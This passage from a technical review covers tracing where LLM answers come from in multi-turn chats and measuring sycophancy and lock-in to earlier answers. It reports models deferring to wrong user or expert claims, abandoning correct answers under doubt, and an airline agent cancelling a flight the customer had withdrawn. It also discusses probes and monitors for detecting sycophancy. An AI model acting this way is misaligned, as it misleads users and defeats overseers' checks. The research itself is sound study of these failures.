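Information can also pass through several replies and tool calls before it reaches an answer. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depends on an earlier message where the agent concluded that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance field in a booking record. The agent had found that record by starting from the customer's user ID. A single pass of attribution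 gave its highest score to the turn just before the claim, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about insurance, so it would not help someone check the claim.

Tokengeist searches backwards from the claim. At each step it scores the sentences in all earlier turns, gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and follows at most three turns. Its next step depends on who wrote the turn.

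| Turn | Next step |
|---|---|
| User or system message | Record it as a source and stop |
| Assistant message | Score the turns before it and continue |
| Tool result | Go to the assistant message that called the tool and continue from there |

The search also stops after eight links by default. Tokengeist then drops any link that scores less than 85 percent of the strongest link from the same turn. It can score links with almost any attribution method, including averaged attention, AT2 and ContextCite.

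The rule for tool results matters here because a tool result is already context. In the airline conversation, the insurance field first appeared in the booking record, and the customer had not mentioned it. Tokengeist traces back past the record to the user ID because the ID determined which record the agent fetched. That last link is needed to check whether the agent opened the right customer's file, but checking the claim about insurance requires the record itself, which appears in the trace only as an intermediate step.

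Tang and colleagues use the term "provenance collapse" for a failure of single-pass attribution in which the original source gets little credit because an assistant message has already incorporated its content. This differs from the familiar problem that models attend less to distant text, though both made sources harder to find in one of their two datasets. There, single-pass attention found 65 percent of sources that were one link from the claim and at most four turns away. It found only 30 percent of sources within the same four turns but two or three links away, and 32 percent of sources one link away but at least ten turns back.

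### What the Tokengeist labels record

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in which assistants used tools. GPT-5.4 selected the claims, and four OpenAI models independently drew a graph of the turns each claim depended on. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and accepted 95 percent of them, some with minor faults. However, an automatic check found formal errors, such as a quotation that did not appear in the cited turn, in 18.9 percent of GPT-5.4's full set. The final labels therefore come mostly from a vote among the four models' graphs. One researcher settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph.

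The main measure is source recall, the fraction of the labelled original sources that a method finds. With averaged attention, recall was 11 to 38 percent in a single pass and 82 to 94 percent with the recursive search, depending on the model and dataset. The table gives averages over the four models that supplied the scores.

| Scoring method | ConFETTI, single pass | ConFETTI, recursive | TauBench, single pass | TauBench, recursive |
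|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 33.7% | 91.9% | 15.4% | 86.9% |
| AT2 | 39.1% | 92.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| ContextCite | 39.1% | 83.9% | 24.0% | 78.2% |
| Text similarity | 58.5% | 80.7% | 39.8% | 76.5% |

The comparison gives recursion some advantage, because a single pass returns at most three turns while a recursive search can return many more. But F1, which also penalises wrongly included turns, improved too. On TauBench, averaged attention's F1 for finding the right turns rose from between 19 and 24 to between 68 and 71.

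Text similarity, in the last row of the table, compares only the meaning of passages and uses nothing from inside a model, yet the recursive search with this method found more than three-quarters of the sources. It recovered the links between turns poorly, with an F1 of about 15 on TauBench compared with about 53 for attention. Its source recall is still important for interpreting the labels, because it shows that a method can find most of the labelled sources without any evidence about what the model used when it wrote the claim.

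The labels record where in the transcript the information can be found. If the tenant's contract says 60 days, a labeller would link the answer to the notice clause, even if the model had taken the figure from its training. In the TauBench half of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 generated the conversations but smaller open models supplied the attention scores, so the scores don't show what GPT-4.1 attended to. The labels can also miss a real source. The TauBench agents worked under a company policy that the recorded conversations leave out, and labellers were told to treat claims that only restate that policy as having no source. Tang and colleagues state that their measures show agreement with an annotation standard and not with the model's internal causes.

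They dealt with part of this problem by having Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write the assistant's messages again and then trace their own text. On the TauBench claims that remained, source recall with averaged attention rose from 31 to 89 percent for Llama and from 27 to 91 percent for Qwen. For 36 of Llama's turns, the researchers also confirmed that attention computed afterwards matched the attention during writing almost exactly. However, the labels recorded where a reader could find the information, and nobody removed the sources to check whether the answers would change.

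### How far back to trace

The number of hops has a large effect on the context share. Suppose a method gives the tenant's contract and messages 10 percent of the credit for an answer, and the model's reasoning 90 percent. The reasoning's own attribution gives 70 percent to the context and 30 percent to earlier reasoning. After one hop, the context has

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.73

or 73 percent. The other 27 percent is now on earlier reasoning, which the analyst can trace in turn. If the division is again 70 to 30 at every hop, the shares are as follows.

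| Hops | Context | Model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 91.9% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

In a real conversation the context share reaches exactly 100 percent if the analyst traces everything back. The first token the model writes has only context before it, so if that token's scores sum to 1, the context gets all the credit. The second token depends on the context and on the first token, whose credit belongs entirely to the context. The same holds for every later token t:

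context share of t = weight on the context + sum over earlier generated tokens i of (weight on i × context share of i) = 1

The argument assumes only that each token's scores sum to 1 and that every generated token passes on all its credit. The total would be the same even if some scores were negative.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents a method called CAGE. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the scores of each generated token to sum to 1, and adds up all the paths back to the prompt. The prompt's scores therefore always sum to 1, which can be useful for ranking the parts of a prompt. CAGE did better than the same scoring methods without the graph in all 80 comparisons based on deleting sentences. On mathematics questions with irrelevant sentences added, it spread credit more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons.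 The paper presents the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

A share that is always 100 percent can't measure reliance, though. It would be 100 percent for both the tenant's correct "60 days" and the mistaken "30 days". It would also be 100 percent for a second "30 days" that the model had copied from its first reply, because the first reply's credit would pass on to the contract and the tenant's questions.

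Tracing that stops early can miss evidence that reaches the answer along many weak paths. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of tracing to models that read images. In one example, an officer's cap in a picture affected the answer through several words in the reasoning, including "wearing" and "badge". Of 176 image patches, the cap's patch ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st along the single strongest path and 2nd when they added up all the paths.

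Yuan and colleagues multiply each path by a factor that depends on its length, and a factor below 1 discounts long paths. In the example above, halving the credit at each extra hop would leave the context with 47 percent of the original total no matter how far the analyst traced, and the rest would be assigned to no source. The context's share would then depend on the discount the analyst chose. To divide overall credit between the image and the text, Yuan and colleagues mask each one, measure how far the response's probability falls, and split the effect with Shapley values. They use the paths only to rank the image's patches and the text's words.

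*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) turns attention weights into a graph of paths leading to the answer. The graph is meant to be more useful for analysis and training than raw attention, but the paper does not claim that attention fully explains reasoning.

An overseer could therefore report that the same answer rests 90 percent on the model's own text, 73 percent on the context or entirely on the context, depending only on where she stopped tracing. This makes a context share hard to interpret without the stopping rule. The right depth depends on her purpose. She needs the answer's direct dependence on the note to predict whether correcting the note would change the answer, but she has to trace back to the contract if she wants to check whether the notice period is right.

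### What could count as the model's own contribution

Full tracing gives the model no credit because it treats each generated token as a mixture of earlier tokens. Reserving a fixed fraction of the credit for the model at each step would give it too much credit when it only copies. If the model copies "60 days" from the contract correctly through ten successive notes and an analyst reserves 20 percent each time, the contract's share falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, although the model added nothing. The model's share has to depend on what it did at each step, which the tracing methods above do not measure.

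The model's own text may include parametric knowledge. Suppose the contract says only that "the statutory notice period applies", and the model writes in its reasoning that this period is 60 days. The clause prompted the note, so a trace leads back to the clause, but the figure came from the weights and the trace doesn't show that. Tokengeist has a similar problem. With its default settings it always keeps the strongest link, so it can return a source for a claim that the model invented, even where the benchmark correctly lists no source. Comparing the clause with the note would show that the model added the figure, since the clause contains no number.

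Chance can also contribute. Suppose that, after reading the contract, the model has a 20 percent chance of writing "30" in its note and an 80 percent chance of writing "60", and the program draws "30". The model then treats that figure as given in everything it writes afterwards. Attribution can explain why "30" had a probability of 20 percent, but nothing in the contract explains why the program drew it. Resampling from just before the note, as Bogdan and colleagues did with reasoning traces, would show that most continuations say "60", so the tenant would know that asking again in a fresh chat would probably help.

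The third possibility is that the model changed the information by reasoning about it. If the tenant gives notice on 10 March, a 60-day period ends on 9 May. That date isn't in the contract, so the model contributes something by working it out, even though every fact it used came from the user. If the model miscalculates and writes 9 April, the trace still leads back to the same facts. The overseer therefore has to check whether each note follows from its sources, as well as where the information came from.

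Tang and colleagues describe a case in which a customer asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then immediately said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight anyway and reported that it had done so. The labelled source of that report is the customer's first request, which is accurate because the agent acted on it. On such faulty claims, recursion with averaged attention raised the F1 for finding the source of the error from 0.16 to 0.66, but the F1 for finding the evidence that should have corrected it stayed at about 0.3. A complete trace back to the customer's words can therefore explain the mistake but omit the message that would have prevented it.

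## Sycophancy and the user's opinion

The tenant now says a friend told her the notice period is 90 days, while her contract still says 60. The model wrote neither statement, so both count as context. A method that only separates context from the model's own output can't distinguish them. Suppose a method that ignores negative scores gives these invented figures for two possible answers.

| Earlier text | Score for "60 days" | Score for "90 days" |
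|---|---|---|
| Notice clause in the contract | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| The friend's opinion | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| The tenant's question | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The answer so far, "Your notice period is" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Context share** | **80%** | **80%** |

The context share is the same for the sound answer, "60 days", and the sycophantic one, "90 days". To tell them apart, an analyst has to compare how much of that share falls on the friend's opinion and how much on the evidence in the clause. Of the points that fall on these two, the friend's opinion gets 6 percent for "60 days" and 94 percent for "90 days".

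This division takes more judgement than sorting text by author, because a single message from the tenant can hold the contract, her question and her friend's view, all under the same role label. If she writes that her friend found a 90-day period in a schedule at the back, that sentence contains both an opinion and a pointer to evidence. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by writing the opinion themselves, so they know exactly where it begins and ends.

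### The Authority Share Index

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, built a measure that works inside the context. Their prompts contain a multiple-choice question, a short biography of an invented expert, and the expert's claim that a particular option is correct. The claim is always wrong. Using integrated gradients, they score every prompt token for its effect on the logit of the letter the model chose, and then compute the Authority Share Index (ASI):

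ASI = positive scores on the authority / (positive scores on the authority + positive scores on the question)

The authority text consists of the expert's biography and claim, and the question text includes the four options. The index leaves out the rest of the prompt, such as the opening words, which can score very high because of their position. An index of 0.5 means that the authority text and the question text contribute equally.

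The questions came from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Nguyen and colleagues took five questions from each subject and paired each question with each of its three wrong options, which gave 855 prompts. They arranged the parts of each prompt in six layouts, two of which had a pair of experts who agreed, and ran every version on five models with 8 billion parameters, for a total of 25,650 items. Each prompt ended with the words "My answer is", and the model's choice was whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability as the next token. An answer counted as sycophantic if it matched the expert's claim and as resistant if it was correct. The comparison left out other wrong answers.

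The average index was higher for sycophantic answers than for resistant ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. For each model, the table gives the largest effect size, which is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The last column converts that effect size into an AUROC, assuming both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

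| Model | Layouts with a significant difference | Largest effect size | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 6 of 6 | 1.74 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.0-8B | 6 of 6 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 of 6 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much of the authority's positive score fell on the claim and how much on the biography. They conclude that claims outweigh credentials, but their statistical test supports a slightly narrower conclusion because it compares sycophantic answers with resistant ones. In four of the five models, the claim's share was larger in sycophantic answers, with effect sizes from 0.35 to 0.76. There was no difference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

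### What a high index can mean

With 855 prompts per layout, even a modest difference between two averages becomes statistically significant, but it may still be a poor guide to a single answer. For the two Llama 3.1 models, the implied AUROC is little better than guessing, even in each model's best layout. Nguyen and colleagues did not set a threshold and count how many sycophantic answers it would catch.

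The index may also partly measure whether the chosen letter appears in the claim. When the expert says A and the model answers A, a habit of repeating recent letters would be enough for the method to give the claim a lot of credit. When the model answers B, the claim contains the wrong letter and is unlikely to raise the score of "B". Part of the gap would therefore appear even in a model that copied letters without any regard for experts. That part would probably appear for correct claims too, but the study doesn't include any.

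The two groups also contain different questions. A model is more likely to give in on a question it can't answer, and there the question gives little support to any letter. The authority's share then rises because the other part of the total has shrunk. The study reports no check that the models could answer the questions without the expert, so some agreement may be coincidence. A model that paid no attention to the expert and answered a fraction a of the questions correctly would, if it spread its errors evenly, still match the wrong claim at a rate of

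(1 − a) / 3

or 25 percent if it guessed at random. The lowest rate in the study, Llama-3.0-8B's 34 percent in one layout, isn't far above that.

Counting only positive scores also affected the results. In a larger set of 75 combinations, the index separated the two groups significantly in 57, while a version with net scores did so in only 31. The net version also became unstable when supporting and opposing scores nearly cancelled, as the net shares did in the tenant's case.

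Nguyen and colleagues then used their scores to change the models' behaviour. For up to 50 sycophantic answers per layout, they replaced the five highest-scoring tokens with padding and recorded how a late hidden state changed. They averaged these changes into one direction and added a multiple of it to the hidden states in new runs. Agreement with the expert fell in all 30 combinations, in the best case from 96 to 25 percent. This isn't strong evidence that the index finds the text responsible for sycophancy, because 25 percent is the rate expected from guessing. A model that ignored the expert and got 60 percent of the questions right would agree with the expert only 13 percent of the time. In four of the five models, the best result after steering was between 24.3 and 25.3 percent. The steered models may have stopped following the expert because they could no longer answer the questions.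 The proportion of correct answers after steering would show whether this happened, which the agreement rate can't do.

### Attention to the user's doubt

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a milder kind of pressure, where the user doubts an answer without proposing another. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The user then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each attention head to recognise when the model abandons a correct answer.

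In Gemma, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes concentrated their attention on the user's doubt and the model's apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread theirs more evenly. The measure was the average attention from the apology and second answer to each of five parts of the conversation: the question, the first answer, the user's doubt, the apology and the second answer.

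The model wrote the apology "You are correct to question me!" only because the user objected. A measure that separates attention to the user's context from attention to the model's own output would still count attention to the apology as attention to the model's output.

This comparison is between heads, so it doesn't show that any head attends more to the doubt when the model changes its answer than when it keeps it. The doubt and the apology also come late in the conversation, so a head that attends mostly to recent text would produce the same pattern. Genadi and colleagues treat the attention patterns as a correlation. Their intervention gives better evidence that the heads contribute to sycophancy. When they shifted the selected heads' outputs away from the sycophantic direction, the proportion of correct answers that Llama abandoned fell from 51.7 to 25.0 percent, while random shifts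 lowered it only to 42.7 percent. In Gemma it fell from 40.7 to 34.4 percent, while random shifts raised it to 45.1 percent. However, the intervention changed the heads' outputs, not which text they attended to.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) report AUROC scores for detecting sycophancy in two tasks. In the answer task, a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. In the feedback task, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution after the user has said, for example, that he wrote it or likes it. As a baseline for their own detector, which groups a model's internal features into functional units, they measured how much attention the answer's tokens gave to the words expressing the user's view. They averaged this attention over the layers and trained a small classifier on the average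 and a few related statistics, such as the maximum.

| Model and task | Attention to the user's view | Sun and colleagues' detector | Consistency of repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, answers | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Gemma2-2B, feedback | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma2-9B-IT, answers | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Gemma2-9B-IT, feedback | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
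| Llama-3.1-8B, feedback | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Attention to the user's view carries some information, but at 0.56 to 0.68 it is too weak to judge single answers. Averaging may have lost some of the signal, since Lookback Lens gives each head its own coefficient and needed both positive and negative ones. Still, the more elaborate detector did only slightly better, and it did worse on Llama's answers. A model has to read the user's view to reject it, so attention to that view may be high whether the model accepts or rejects it.

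### Where agreement enters the reasoning

The Authority Share Index measures the model's answer straight after "My answer is", before the model can write any reasoning. A reasoning model writes a lot of its own text between the user's opinion and the answer. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences in that text that commit the model to agreeing with the user.

The questions came from ARC, a collection of school science exams. Duszenko gave each one to the model ten times without pressure and kept it only if the model was right more than half the time. A user then chatted for a few turns, sharing a worry or a personal stake, before asking the question and suggesting a wrong answer. Duszenko found that merely suggesting a wrong answer in a single message did not reliably make these models adopt it.

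To find the decisive sentences, Duszenko resampled the reasoning, as Bogdan and colleagues had done, with 20 rollouts from each sentence boundary. The importance of a sentence is

accuracy of rollouts from just before it − accuracy of rollouts from just after it

and a sentence is a sycophantic anchor if accuracy falls by at least 50 percentage points. In one conversation, a user says that a tsunami destroyed her grandmother's village, asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model begins by favouring the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it gives the destroyed village as a reason for the user's answer, and the log-odds of the correct answer over the suggested one drop from 5.4 to −2.4.

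Duszenko ran more than 200,000 rollouts on 509 conversations, 101 of which ended in agreement with the user. Duszenko then used probes on the hidden state at the end of each sentence to distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the probes reached a balanced accuracy of 74 to 85 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of sentence, so guessing gives 50 percent.

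The table shows two further tests. The first pair of columns gives results for separate probes that test for the signal at the end of the prompt and at the end of the anchor. The second pair compares a probe with a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains. In this second test, a sentence counts as an anchor if it changes accuracy by at least 20 points.

| Model | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at end of anchor | Probe, 20-point anchors | Words only, 20-point anchors |
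|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 73% | 92% | 77% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67% | 78% | 67% | 76% |

Llama was the only model in which the hidden states gave a clear advantage over reading the text. For a monitor that can read the reasoning, a word classifier would do about as well in two other models and better in Falcon. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines attention with a different kind of memory, stores the signal somewhere the probes did not cover. The word "user" appeared ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones, but a rule based only on that word did little better than guessing.

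Duszenko concludes that agreement builds during generation and is not settled by the prompt. The probes alone are weak support for this, since 68 percent is well above chance and a simple probe can miss information that the network uses. The rollouts are more convincing, because accuracy could not fall by 50 points at an anchor unless at least half the continuations before it still reached the correct answer. Duszenko reports that 87 percent of the sycophantic traces contain an anchor, so in most of them the model could easily have reached the right answer even after reading the user's suggestion.

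The reported number of sycophantic anchors is hard to reconcile with the average trace length. Duszenko counted 1,462 anchors, about 14.5 per sycophantic trace, but *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, July 2026) gives an average trace length of about 20 sentences. Accuracy can fall by 50 points only twice in a row before it has to recover, so a 20-sentence trace has room for at most 14 such falls, and only if accuracy keeps swinging between 100 percent and zero. Either the sycophantic traces were longer than average or the labels are looser than the definition. The argument from the rollouts requires only one real anchor per trace, but the probes were trained on all the labels.

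### Restoring the original reasoning

If a model's own reasoning causes it to agree with the user, replacing that reasoning should restore the correct answer even while the user's opinion stays in the prompt. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talked Out of the Truth* with models that reason about images. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then had a user assert a wrong answer in five different ways. They intervened on the hardest cases, in which the model had given in to all five. They replaced the reasoning it had written under pressure with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the image and the user's assertion in place, and asked only for a final answer.

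On MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with figures, 79.2 percent of the sycophantic answers reverted to the correct answer. On PathVQA, where the study used yes-or-no questions about pathology images, only 31.4 percent did. Of the three models tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Grok-4.2-Reasoning recovered the correct answer in almost every case on MathVision, and GPT-5.4-Mini did so in half.

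The user's assertion affected most of the MathVision answers by the mediated route, through the model's own text. On PathVQA, much of the influence remained even when the reasoning before the answer was sound, so the assertion probably also acted directly. Islam and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more where the model has to derive the answer in several steps. Part of the MathVision result may have a simpler explanation, which is that correct reasoning usually states or nearly states the answer, and the model may only have had to repeat it. The reverse experiment, which would keep the reasoning produced under pressure but remove the user's assertion, would show how much harm the reasoning does alone.

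Both studies suggest that sycophancy can look like reliance on the model's own output. Suppose the tenant's model reasons, "Her friend's information is probably more recent than the contract, so the period is 90 days," and then answers "90 days". A direct split would probably attribute most of the answer to that sentence and little to the tenant's message. An overseer who checked for sycophancy by looking for high context shares would miss it. She might even conclude that the model was relying too much on its own earlier answer, which needs a different remedy. If the model had answered without reasoning first, the same deference to the friend would have produced a high context share.

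Tracing the credit back through the reasoning helps only if the analyst then counts the credit for the friend and the credit for the contract separately. The sentence about the friend also mentions the contract, so some of its credit will go to the clause it dismisses.

### Changing the user's words

A measure called SWAY varies the wording of the user's view and compares the model's answers. It avoids having to decide where to assign credit for an answer, and it can work on closed models because it needs no attention weights, gradients or hidden states. In the tenant's case, one version of her message could say she is fairly sure the period is 60 days, and another could say 90. Suppose the model answers "90 days" 2 percent of the time after the first message and 40 percent after the second, and otherwise answers "60 days". The log-odds of "90 days" rise by about 3.5, and since the contract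 is the same in both versions, her stated view must be responsible.

If the model writes its reasoning afresh each time, the comparison captures the total effect of the opinion but can't show which sentence carried that effect into the answer. It also describes how the model tends to respond to such messages, while the Authority Share Index and the probes are meant to describe a single existing answer.

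Islam and colleagues' results show how much the wording of a user's message affects whether a model switches to the user's wrong answer. The table gives the rate at which a single message caused this switch, averaged over five models.

| How the user presents the wrong answer | Average rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| States it flatly | 58% |
| Claims authority | 45% |
| Says that others agree | 40% |
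| Says that he believes it | 30% |
| Says that he is confident | 24% |

A flat statement worked better than a claim to authority. This result doesn't depend on any attribution method, and it fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues about claims and credentials. To check that the differences did not come from one phrase, Islam and colleagues wrote three more versions of each message and repeated the single-message test on part of the data. The spread between the five kinds of pressure was about twice the spread between versions of the same kind. The flat statement still ranked first and authority second, but the order of the other three was only partly stable. Comparing two wordings therefore requires several versions of each.

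### When the user is worth believing

The experiments with suggested answers label a response sycophantic when it matches a suggestion that the researchers know to be wrong. But agreeing can be reasonable given only the information in the prompt. For example, a model might give 60 percent to option B on a four-option question and about 13 percent to each of the others. If an expert who is right nine times out of ten, and whose errors fall evenly on the other options, then says A, the probability of A should rise to about 81 percent by Bayes' rule. Every expert in the study by Nguyen and colleagues was wrong, but nothing in the prompts revealed this. On average, the models agreed with a lone expert 62 percent of the time and with a pair 79 percent. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as the effect of added pressure, but two independent experts would also be better evidence than one.

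Testing first what a model knows removes some of this ambiguity. Islam and colleagues kept only questions the model had answered correctly, and Duszenko and colleagues required more than five correct answers out of ten. But a model that passes with six correct answers can still learn from a reliable expert. Duszenko and colleagues also separate harmful agreement from "benign user adaptation". A model can be right to follow the user where people may legitimately differ, such as over which remarks they find hateful. They chose science questions because those have fixed answers.

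In Genadi and colleagues' experiment, the user doubted the model's answers without offering evidence. On TruthfulQA, 21 percent of all Gemma's answers went from correct to incorrect and 11 percent went from incorrect to correct. The doubt therefore changed about 40 percent of the initially correct answers to wrong ones and corrected about 23 percent of the initially wrong ones. It did more harm than good, but a detector that responds to the influence of the user's doubt might well flag the corrections along with the new errors.

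A model is sycophantic when its agreement depends too little on whether the user has good grounds. A model that accepts 90 percent of correct suggestions and 20 percent of wrong ones is using the user's opinion as evidence, while one that accepts 90 percent of both is only agreeing. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires both correct and wrong suggestions. If the Authority Share Index were just as high when a model rightly accepted a correct claim, it would measure agreement, not sycophancy.

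An analyst can run a similar check on a single answer in the tenant's case by changing the friend's "90 days" and the contract's notice clause one at a time. If the answer matches the friend's figure each time, regardless of the clause, the model is deferring to him against the evidence. If the contract doesn't mention notice, his figure may be the best information in the chat, and the model can reasonably repeat it if it attributes it to him.

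## How earlier replies steer later ones

When the tenant asks again, the model can give its first reply more weight than the contract, just as it can with her friend's opinion. Lock-in occurs when a model keeps an answer because it has already given it, despite evidence that should change it. Researchers test for lock-in by changing the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages the same.

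### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Much of this work grew out of an experiment that did not alter the model's replies. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took tasks with complete instructions and had a simulated user reveal the same information over several turns. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user starts by asking when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, and may mention the melting only at the end. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will give 3 hours. The correct answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, but the model's first answer is already in the conversation when the user mentions the melting.

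Average performance across six kinds of task fell from 90 percent with the full instructions to 65 percent with the divided ones, and all 15 models did worse. Laban and colleagues found that models make assumptions early, propose complete solutions too soon and then rely on them too heavily.

The drop alone does not show that the earlier replies caused it, because the divided version also scatters the information and requires the model to decide at each turn whether it knows enough to answer. Huang and colleagues tested the replies more directly by hiding them on 103 of the mathematics problems, and accuracy partly recovered. In one of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and built on it. In another, it had wrongly concluded that the problem was impossible.

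### Changing a single answer

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong planted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer, kept everything else the same, and then asked a different question about the same thing. He calls the difference in the log-odds of a second "Yes" between the two cases the coupling. For example, if the model answers "Yes" to the second question with probability 0.8 after a "Yes" and 0.5 after a "No", the coupling is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.4.

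Armstrong wrote six questions for each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups and asked every pair in both orders, for a total of 3,600 ordered pairs. In 21 of the 22 models, the planted word changed the probability of "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models, the change was 71 points.

A positive coupling means the first answer pulls the second in the same direction. Many couplings were negative, especially after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

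| Model | Pairs with positive coupling before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% (12% in a later release) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% |

A negative coupling can be consistent. Someone who has just called a tomato a fruit should be less inclined to call it a vegetable, and both questions are in the set. But the content of the questions can't explain the most extreme results. Qwen3-0.6B had a positive coupling on every pair, so it was probably repeating the previous word. The later release of Qwen3-4B had a negative coupling on 88 percent of pairs, although many of the questions call for matching answers, such as whether most judges are honest and whether they are trustworthy. Armstrong did not decide in advance which answers are consistent with each other, which would be necessary to separate consistency from the mere influence of an earlier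 answer.

The planted answer changes the model's hidden state in a similar way whatever the topic. Armstrong subtracted the hidden state after "No" from the hidden state after "Yes" and averaged these differences over many questions to get a single direction. Resetting the hidden states to a typical value along that direction, over a range of layers, left at most 17 percent of the coupling in any model. Resetting them along a random direction left most of it.

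The trace's effect on the next answer is much less stable. In the later release of Qwen3-4B, the proportion of positive couplings rose from 12 to 81 percent when Armstrong changed only the system prompt, from one describing a survey respondent to one describing a helpful assistant. Resetting the direction also affects more than the influence of earlier answers. In the original Qwen3-4B, it reversed the answers to about a third of questions asked on their own, so the direction carries some of the model's general readiness to say yes.

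These conversations contain no new evidence, and the second question always differs from the first. They measure how an earlier answer influences a later one, a broader effect than lock-in.

### Showing the model its first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the same question twice. A model first chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. The second prompt either showed that choice or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice presented as coming from another model, with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blanked out. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked.

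They ran 2,000 questions through every combination with Gemma 3 12B. The table gives the percentage of final answers that differed from the first answer.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Real cities, opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
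| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the model could see its first answer and the advice was blank, it never changed that answer. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new information about the city.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying its first answer without rereading the question. They used a task the model always got right, picking the even number from two, and planted a wrong first answer. The model changed the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8 percent of the time, so copying can't be the whole explanation. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though some of the advice may have encouraged it to.

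Text in the prompt might also outweigh what the model recalls from its weights. To test this, one experiment listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so the evidence and the first answer were both in the text, as they are in the tenant's chat. Showing the first answer still roughly halved how often the model changed its answer, from 33.2 to 17.2 percent.

Changing an answer less often is not necessarily a mistake. If the model has confidence c in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

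c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If the model's initial confidence is c = 0.8 and an adviser with accuracy a = 0.7 disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.63, so it should keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden and the adviser was 70 percent accurate, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.96. With a 50 percent accurate adviser, whose advice carries no information, the threshold was still 0.77.

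Gemma therefore overreacted to opposing advice but also favored its first answer when that answer was shown. Under opposing advice, its final confidence in the first answer averaged 0.30 below the Bayesian figure when the answer was hidden and 0.09 above it when the answer was shown. Showing the answer made the model less likely to change it, but also brought its average confidence closer to what the evidence warranted. With blank advice, there was no overreaction to offset, and showing the answer left the model overconfident by 0.21. A low rate of change is therefore weak evidence of lock-in unless one also knows how strong the opposing evidence was.

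### Whose answer it is

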